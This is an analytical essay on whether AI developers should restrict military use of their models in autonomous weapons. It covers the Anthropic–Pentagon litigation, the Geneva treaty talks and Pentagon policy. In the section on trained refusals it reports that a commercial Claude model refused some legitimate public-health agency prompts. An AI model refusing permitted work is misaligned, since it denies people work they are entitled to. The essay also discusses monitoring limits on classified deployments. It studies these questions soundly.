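# Should AI companies set limits on autonomous weapons that governments have not agreed?

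## What it means for an AI company to limit weapons use beyond the law

Armed forces now buy general-purpose AI models, which can summarise documents, write code, analyse images and carry out tasks for users. A handful of American companies build the most capable models, and some of these companies attach conditions to the sale. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, forbids the United States military to use it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. No treaty or United States statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, so the condition on weapons goes beyond the law. People in government, industry and the humanitarian world disagree about whether companies should set such limits.

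Anthropic and the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) took their disagreement over Claude's use in autonomous weapons to court in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* begins by setting out both positions. Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that a government that wants Claude must agree not to use it that way. The Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The dispute is about both technology and authority, and a company could be right that its model is unreliable and still have no good claim to the final decision.

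The dispute is recent. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude only since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in the same case. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the product for any purpose the law permits. In June President Donald Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without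 the government's knowledge and approval.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The wording is somewhat narrower, covering companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct at odds with the policy, and agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

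The Pentagon is reorganising for autonomous warfare. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a December memo set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). States are moving more slowly. The agenda for their November session in Geneva was still to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, wants governments to write the rules, and in October it published *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

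### Autonomous weapons and software that suggests targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's main directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and an ICRC position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), use almost the same definition.

According to the ICRC's paper, sensors on the weapon measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals. The weapon strikes when these readings match a general "target profile", for example the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object that will set it off, and probably will not know in advance which one it will be, or exactly when and where. This process does not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines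 as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive.

A clear example is the Israeli Harpy drone, mentioned in Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. An operator decides to launch it, but its sensors determine which radar it hits.

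Software that only suggests targets falls outside the definition. For example, a language model might read intercepted messages and surveillance reports, then give an officer a ranked list of buildings that may house an enemy headquarters. The officer decides whether to attack, and a crew fires. The ICRC calls such tools decision support systems and treats them separately. They are already widely used. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, cites Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and argues that neither law nor policy has dealt properly with the civilian harm that may result.

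A company that forbids only autonomous weapons still allows the more likely military use of its model, because a general-purpose model fits much more easily into planning software that lists targets for an officer to approve than into a drone. The distinction between such software and an autonomous weapon also depends on officers examining the list. If they approve every target without examining it, the software has in practice chosen the targets, though nobody would classify it as an autonomous weapon.

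### Degrees of human control

Specialists describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that runs from finding a target to striking it.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The operator may select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model. The weapon can still do a lot by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its course after losing the radio signal.

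With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles are a familiar example. The ICRC finds that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who can intervene in real time, and that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present.

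With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can operate this way. It can reportedly find, choose and hit targets even where jamming has cut its radio link. A person still decides to launch the drone, though no human chooses the target.

The same machine can move between these categories. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. As Just Security points out, the category depends as much on the customer's rules as on the engineering. Leaving out a feature is therefore not enough for an AI developer to keep its model out of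 autonomous weapons. The developer has to restrict how the customer operates the weapon, which is much harder to observe.

The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes those that a person supervises, whereas people who object to "fully autonomous" weapons often mean only those that nobody supervises. A developer that prohibited "autonomous weapons" without defining them could unintentionally prohibit missile defences that navies have run under supervision for years.

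States also disagree about how much human control is enough. Many of them, along with the ICRC, want *meaningful human control* over the use of force. The Pentagon asks for *appropriate levels of human judgment*, a looser standard because it does not require a human to approve each attack. Neither phrase has an agreed meaning, and American diplomats said in 2016 that theirs was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the circumstances.

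The Pentagon and the ICRC support some of the same practical limits on autonomous weapons but disagree about what should be binding. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request instructions. The ICRC also wants limits on time and area, along with limits on the type of target, effective supervision and a way to switch the weapon off. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those aimed at people, while the Pentagon relies on its own testing, senior officials and commanders.

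### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as to any other weapon. Under the rule of *distinction*, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians taking no direct part in the fighting or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Under *proportionality*, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under *precautions*, those who plan an attack must do what they feasibly can to verify the target and spare civilians. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether new weapons are lawful, and the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own directive.

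These rules restrict autonomy without banning it, because they govern whom an attack strikes and what effects it has. Apart from the separate treaties on mines, they do not name autonomous weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles over open sea easily passes that test.

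Harder cases depend on interpretation. The ICRC argues that a commander must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating the weapon, because there is no later chance to do so. On that view, using a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and attacks on people are close to impossible to carry out lawfully, because a person's status can change in seconds. Governments have accepted part of this. The Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts text on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, confirmed in 2023 that compliance with these rules requires control, a finding the ICRC cites in its submission to the UN Secretary-General. But the experts did not agree that a human must approve each strike, and the ICRC itself asks for a new treaty to make the prohibitions explicit.

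Whether a company's limit goes beyond the law therefore depends partly on whose reading of the law one accepts. Government lawyers in the Anthropic case described Claude, like other AI models, as a "black box". If the ICRC is right about opaque weapons, a system that let such a model choose human targets would probably already be illegal, and a company that refused to allow it would only be insisting on existing law. If the Pentagon may legally approve the system after testing and legal review, the refusal adds a new restriction.

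### Four ways for a developer to set a limit

A developer can refuse to sell, write conditions into a contract or usage policy, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor how customers use it. Each works differently on a classified network, a closed computer system for secret work that the supplier cannot ordinarily access. The August 2026 ruling describes in some detail how they work for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users.

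**Refusing to sell** is the only one of the four that does not depend on the customer's conduct or the model's behaviour, because a model that the developer never delivers cannot guide a weapon. But refusal also rules out uses the company does not object to, such as translation or defence against hackers. If the company sells for those purposes only, it has to rely on contract terms again. Refusal also does not stop rivals from selling. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

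**A contract or usage policy** can be far more precise. The policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations while prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare. But the court found it to be a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means or check directly. If a military unit broke the terms, the company could end the contract or sue, but on a secret network it would probably learn of the breach only from the customer, a contractor or a leak. The limit therefore depends largely on how much weight government lawyers and officials give to a signed promise. They may give it considerable weight, since the Pentagon's determination to remove the words suggests that it did not regard them as empty. Rosen, who wants proper rules for military AI, still considers contracts a poor substitute for them.

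**Training the model to refuse** builds the limit into the product, so it still applies where the developer cannot monitor use. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can alter its behaviour only by training a replacement. But the model can seldom tell what a request is for. The same request to identify vehicles in a photograph could serve a human analyst or an autonomous drone. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use, so they may discover a refusal and reject the model. Trump's June memorandum makes rejection more likely, since officials could well interpret a trained refusal as giving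 a company the power to prevent use.

**Technical monitoring** weakens most when a model moves to a classified network. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company cannot see how it is used and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Other arrangements might restore some oversight. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly negotiated for cloud-only deployment and for its own security-cleared engineers to work inside the Pentagon.

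Most of these technical facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a reason to stress its lack of control, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage a deployed model. But the government did not rebut them, and by August it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. A developer that cannot interfere with a military operation also cannot tell whether the military is keeping to the agreed limits.

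Eight cases help to test the arguments over such limits. The Geneva talks bear on the claim that companies should wait for governments to agree on rules, and United States policy bears on the claim that existing safeguards make a company's limits unnecessary. The manufacturers of landmine parts and execution drugs show whether refusing a lawful lethal use is an accepted business choice, and Google's abandoned pledge shows whether voluntary limits last. Anthropic's restrictions test the argument that a maker knows best where its model is unreliable, and the government's response in court tests the argument that a supplier that sets conditions is a security risk. The suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms bear on the objection that refusing is pointless when a competitor will sell. Starlink's role in Ukraine raises the objection that private companies should not make foreign policy.

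## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The claim that companies should wait for governments to agree on rules depends on whether governments are likely to agree. Governments have been trying to agree on autonomous weapons since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its main text holds general provisions, and separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The latest of the five protocols dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Much of the detail on the closed meetings comes from the arms diplomacy newsletter written by Løvold, who openly favours a treaty on autonomous weapons.

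### Guiding principles and a mandate

After the 2013 decision, experts met informally for three years. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of a later meeting. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reprints in part.

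Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. States should check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and theft by terrorists. Some of the principles favour the technology. States should not hamper its peaceful uses, and should consider whether autonomous weapons could help armed forces comply with the law. States did not agree on how much human control to require, only that interaction between people and machines "may take various forms". The principles are not legally binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

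In November 2023 the parties gave the Group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus and by the end of 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats use the word "instrument" for anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so states that wanted a binding ban and states that opposed one could both accept the task.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, put forward a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text. He later counted 30 days of formal meetings over the three years, according to the United Nations' transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

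In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. But In den Bosch had admitted in March that states would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, ThePrint reported.

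### The text that states adopted in September 2026

The Group adopted its report on 4 September, its last scheduled day, after In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats continue past a deadline. The report includes a common description of an autonomous weapon, which the states had failed to agree on for a decade.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described "a functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without anyone intervening. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch read an interpretation of the final wording into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. The Group rejected proposals to include purpose. A weapon falls outside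 the description if soldiers pick out the particular enemy formation it attacks, but inside it if they give the weapon only a class of targets and it finds examples itself.

On this reading, a drone with an autonomous mode probably counts as an autonomous weapon even if its users normally approve each target. Companies and armed forces tend instead to classify a weapon by how they intend to use it.

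The rolling text followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, in which states ban the weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest. The July 2026 draft, for example, prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires.

States disagree about how much of this survived. France and Spain said the adopted text kept both tiers, and France called its prohibitions clear. Brazil said the final version diluted the prohibitions and failed to acknowledge even the existing ban on weapons with unpredictable or uncontrollable effects. Cuba regretted that the two tiers were gone. Either way, the prohibitions add little to the law. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that it understood every "must" in the text as a reference to obligations states already have.

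The adopted elements require control and human judgment so that those who use the weapons comply with the law. According to Italy's summary, people may exercise that control directly or indirectly. The text also includes legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the text requires constant, direct human control, and that the terms "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard.

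The final text dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability, which Brazil said had appeared in every earlier version. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had earlier removed a whole paragraph over one word. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he did not want to replace it with "should" because a weaker word might weaken existing obligations. He explained the decision in the Group's final session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

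France listed other questions that remain for later: limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and legal reviews of modified systems. The United States also wanted more time on modifications. The question of modifications would matter a good deal to an AI developer, because companies replace their models often and an armed force might need a new legal review each time.

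### The two rules that the Red Cross wants added

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it needed two more rules, both of which are in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

One of the ICRC's proposals is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC doubts that armies could use such weapons lawfully, and it fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

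The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars, missiles and warships. Civilian objects can become lawful targets temporarily. A bus is a military objective while it carries troops in the morning, but by the afternoon it may be full of commuters, and a weapon activated that morning would not detect the change. A tank remains a military objective throughout. The restriction appeared in earlier versions of the rolling text but was dropped before July.

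The ICRC's proposed limits are probably the nearest thing to a public standard that a developer could copy into a contract. However, the ICRC describes them as additional to existing law, so a company that copied them could not claim merely to be enforcing the law. They are also narrower than a general ban. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a warship, so a developer that forbids all autonomous weapons is stricter than the ICRC.

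### How one state can stop the others

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that the chair declares a decision adopted if no party objects. They do not vote. A new protocol has to go through several stages:

1. The Group of Governmental Experts agrees on a report and recommendations.
2. The parties, at an annual meeting or at a review conference, decide what the Group will do next.
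3. The Group drafts an instrument under that mandate.
4. The parties adopt the result as a protocol.
5. Each state chooses whether to join, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has done so.

A single objection can halt any of the first four stages. The fifth already protects objectors, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. A state that objects is therefore using its veto to stop other states from making a CCW rule for themselves. It may have reasons to block a rule it would not have to join. At the preparatory meeting, India warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye denied that the September text reflects customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

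Objectors can also use procedure to stall the talks. In 2025 the annual meeting of the parties lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. When the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

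Some of the rule's defenders want a treaty. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, because the convention brings together states with very different security interests. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join.

Negotiations can start without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties and counted 66 that had said before September that they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. That is only one more than needed, and some of those parties may not be willing to negotiate over Russian and American objections. States can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they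 did in the 1990s when it failed to ban landmines.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who led the committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. Under it, states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, and finish a draft protocol by the end of the talks. A pro-treaty group of seven states wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. According to Jurist, the seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

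The larger European powers took a middle position. France and Germany, with Belgium and Singapore, had prepared a paper of options that included simply continuing the existing talks and the Article 8 route. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work for any mandate everyone could accept. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support and avoided the word "negotiate".

The United States asked for several years of talks, more meeting days, expert subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion.

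The conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran over into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the mandate shrank:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
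| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its chief delegate reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, but says it was Russia that held out at the end. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, also attributes the weak outcome mainly to Russia, and lists the United States and Israel among the opponents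 of binding rules.

The Group now has a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

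Even if everything goes well, a protocol could not take effect before 2029. It would not bind American forces unless the United States joined, and on present evidence the United States would not join.

### Who wants a treaty, and who counted

Several numbers circulate, and they measure different things.

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. The recorded vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so a state that prefers guidelines could have voted for it.

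The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots, which monitored statements at the Review Conference and published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist more carefully described the 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three quarters of its members. Reuters put the number of states supporting binding rules at around 100.

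In August, Stop Killer Robots also counted 130 countries that had at some time expressed support for a treaty. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so the list must include countries that are not parties. The campaign has an interest in high totals, but its figures fit the committee vote well enough to show that a large majority of governments wants to negotiate, and that a sizeable majority of CCW parties is at least willing to consider binding rules.

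### The argument that existing law is enough

Russia made the most direct case against a treaty at the preparatory meeting. It said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it had heard no convincing argument for new preemptive restrictions. It sees large advantages in these weapons and believes they can reduce the harm that war does. It accepts human control as an important means of complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

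The American position is less absolute. At the same meeting, the United States welcomed the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the passages on human judgment, and asked for further work on how existing rules apply. It wants whatever the Group produces to be voluntary, and it argued that the Group must keep up with rapid changes in technology and state practice.

There are good reasons for this view. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions cover every weapon, including those not yet invented, while a treaty that names a technology may become outdated. Some autonomous weapons, such as missile defences, save lives. Where a weapon must tell soldiers from civilians and cannot, using it is already illegal, and a second prohibition would not change its legal status.

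But if existing law is enough, restating it should have been easy, yet Brazil complained that the September text would not even repeat the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Türkiye's statement suggests an innocent reason. Türkiye has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which contains much of the modern law on attacks, and it did not want a technical report to make that protocol's rules universal. The United States has not ratified the protocol either. A state can therefore accept the substance of a rule and still object to the wording. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that existing law is not quite the same for every state.

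The Russian version is also weak because it lets each army judge how much control the law requires. Austria warned of a myriad of national interpretations. Opaque AI models make this worse, because outsiders can rarely tell after a strike whether the commander had good reason to trust the model.

### Does a gap in the law give companies a reason to fill it?

The gap-filling argument is that the developers of the underlying technology may set limits on autonomous weapons until governments do, because those limits can prevent some of the harm in the meantime. Its premises are that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, that states have not written specific rules for them, and that no binding rule can take effect for years.

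The people most disappointed in November did not draw this conclusion. Stop Killer Robots, which had always been prepared for consensus to fail, wanted states to use Article 8 or another forum. Løvold also concludes that states should pursue rules elsewhere. Both want a smaller group of governments to act when the full group is deadlocked. This does not refute the argument for company limits, since a company can act next month and a new treaty process cannot, but the treaty's own supporters offer that argument little help.

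Whether it stands depends on what "governments have not agreed" means. The record in Geneva supports three different interpretations.

**A majority wants rules and a few states are blocking them.** The best evidence is the vote of 163 to 5 and the way the mandate lost its content overnight. If this is right, a company that refuses to supply autonomous weapons is not simply imposing its own morality on the world, because most governments want to negotiate rules in the same area and the procedure lets a handful of them prevent it.

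Most governments have voted to negotiate, but they are still far from agreeing on what to ban. The only text that all of them accepted contains no ban on weapons aimed at people. A company could still base its limits on the ICRC's two rules and promise to replace them with the protocol if one takes effect. That would be more defensible than a rule its own executives invented, because other people could check the company's limits against a public standard and object if the company changed them.

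A critic would answer that a majority of the world's governments has no authority over the American military, and that international law rests on consent. This is true, but a company can decline a sale without authority over the buyer, as long as it has the right to choose its business. The objection is stronger if the buyer cannot get a comparable product elsewhere, because the company's refusal then restricts the buyer much as a rule would.

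**The states that matter militarily have refused a binding rule.** Russia, the United States and Israel voted no. India wants more deliberation, and Türkiye opposes any binding instrument. On this view, there is no gap for companies to fill, because the governments whose forces would use the weapons have considered a binding rule and rejected it. An American developer that imposes its own limit contradicts its government's decision and restrains American forces but not Russian ones.

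This interpretation fits an American company's situation better than the idea of a blocked majority does, because the United States is both the customer in the main dispute and one of the five. Still, in Geneva Washington refused to bind itself internationally. It did not decide that every supplier must provide every lawful product, and a government can want freedom of action for itself without denying it to its contractors. Whether the United States has made that decision about suppliers at home is a question of domestic policy. The military powers also do not form a bloc. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate, and China told the preparatory meeting that it supports the continued development of rules within the CCW.

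If the refusal is what counts, a company cannot justify its limit by saying that the talks are unfinished. It needs a reason that would still hold if its government's refusal were final, such as evidence that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets.

**States disagree about what to forbid.** They took until 2026 to describe an autonomous weapon, and in 2025 they were still arguing over the rolling text's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The questions about modified systems and testing are open because they are difficult, with or without Russian obstruction.

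The diplomats' difficulty with definitions is a reason for a company to be modest about its own, but it is less of an obstacle for a company because a contract needs wording that only two parties can apply, not wording that 128 governments will accept. "A person must approve each target before the weapon fires" is clear enough to sign, whatever "meaningful human control" turns out to mean. But it would also rule out supervised defences against missiles, where there may be no time to approve anything. A developer that wants to allow those defences has to write exceptions, which means making judgments about warfare that it may not be qualified to make.

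American and Russian diplomats both accepted the September description, so a developer that used it could not fairly be accused of inventing its own definition of an autonomous weapon. But the description fits physical weapons better than it fits a language model on a distant server. A contract would have to specify whether such a model becomes part of a "functionally integrated combination" when its output steers a drone.

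The November conference is best described as a few states blocking a majority, though states still disagree about what any future rule should say. The gap-filling argument is therefore of limited use to an American developer, whose main military customer is one of the states that refused. It can support a narrow limit that the company takes from public proposals and presents as provisional, but not a claim to be acting for the international community, which has not agreed on a rule.

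A company that calls its limit provisional should also say what would end it. The Group may well recommend a non-binding framework in 2028 that has American and Russian support but does not ban weapons that target people. Governments would then have agreed on something, and a company whose only reason for its limit was the lack of an agreement would have to drop the limit or find another reason to keep it.

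## United States policy on autonomous weapons and the demand for "any lawful use"

The United States voted against binding rules in Geneva, but since 2012 the Pentagon has regulated autonomous weapons through an internal order, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which it updated in 2023. People who consider company limits unnecessary can point to this order, because it requires more of a new weapon than any treaty does.

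The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out how the armed forces can get permission to build and use them, and does not ban them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive helps the United States to go on developing and buying such weapons, as long as the Pentagon follows existing law and its own procedures.

### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

The central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, and against what kind of target, has probably exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the object the weapon hits.

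The testing rules are more concrete. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If they change the weapon later, they must check that the change has not weakened its safety features. Operators need displays they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require relevant staff to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. Government lawyers have called Claude a black box, so a general-purpose model might fail this requirement unless officials set a low standard for understanding.

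The directive allows some mistakes. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since no weapon is free of error, but it leaves officials to decide what error rate is acceptable.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, they examine the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they examine test results, operator training, the final legal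 review and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. If a weapon were built around a frontier model, officials would have to decide whether each new version of the model was a substantial change.

### Exemptions, the waiver and the secrecy of reviews

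Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Weapons that use non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment are also exempt. All of these must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out software that only suggests targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers how the Pentagon could treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon would have to change its definitions to do this, which could bring language models that help to plan attacks within the directive.

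In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Comparing the current text with the Department of Defense's original version shows how the rules have moved:

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
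| Bounds on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Armed drone that loses its radio link | A semi-autonomous drone must not select new targets | No separate rule, but a drone meant to select new targets counts as autonomous |
| Defensive weapons that skip the senior review | Those protecting bases and crewed platforms | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver of the senior review | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, although a separate paragraph still obliges the services to review legality |

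Some of these changes tighten the rules and others loosen them. Kahn (2023) judged in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the update clarified the policy without changing much of substance.

Little is publicly known about how the review has worked. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had granted waivers. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about new weapons is normal, and the prospect of a review may discourage bad proposals before anyone submits them. But a supplier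 cannot tell from outside whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

### The order to rewrite the directive

A deputy secretary of defence signed each version of the directive, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. Nobody did so in 2025, but on 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum (White House) that gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that to keep pace with AI. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster.

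A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire as well as civilian harm (DefenseScoop, 2026). Soldiers therefore have as much reason to care about the rules as humanitarian groups do.

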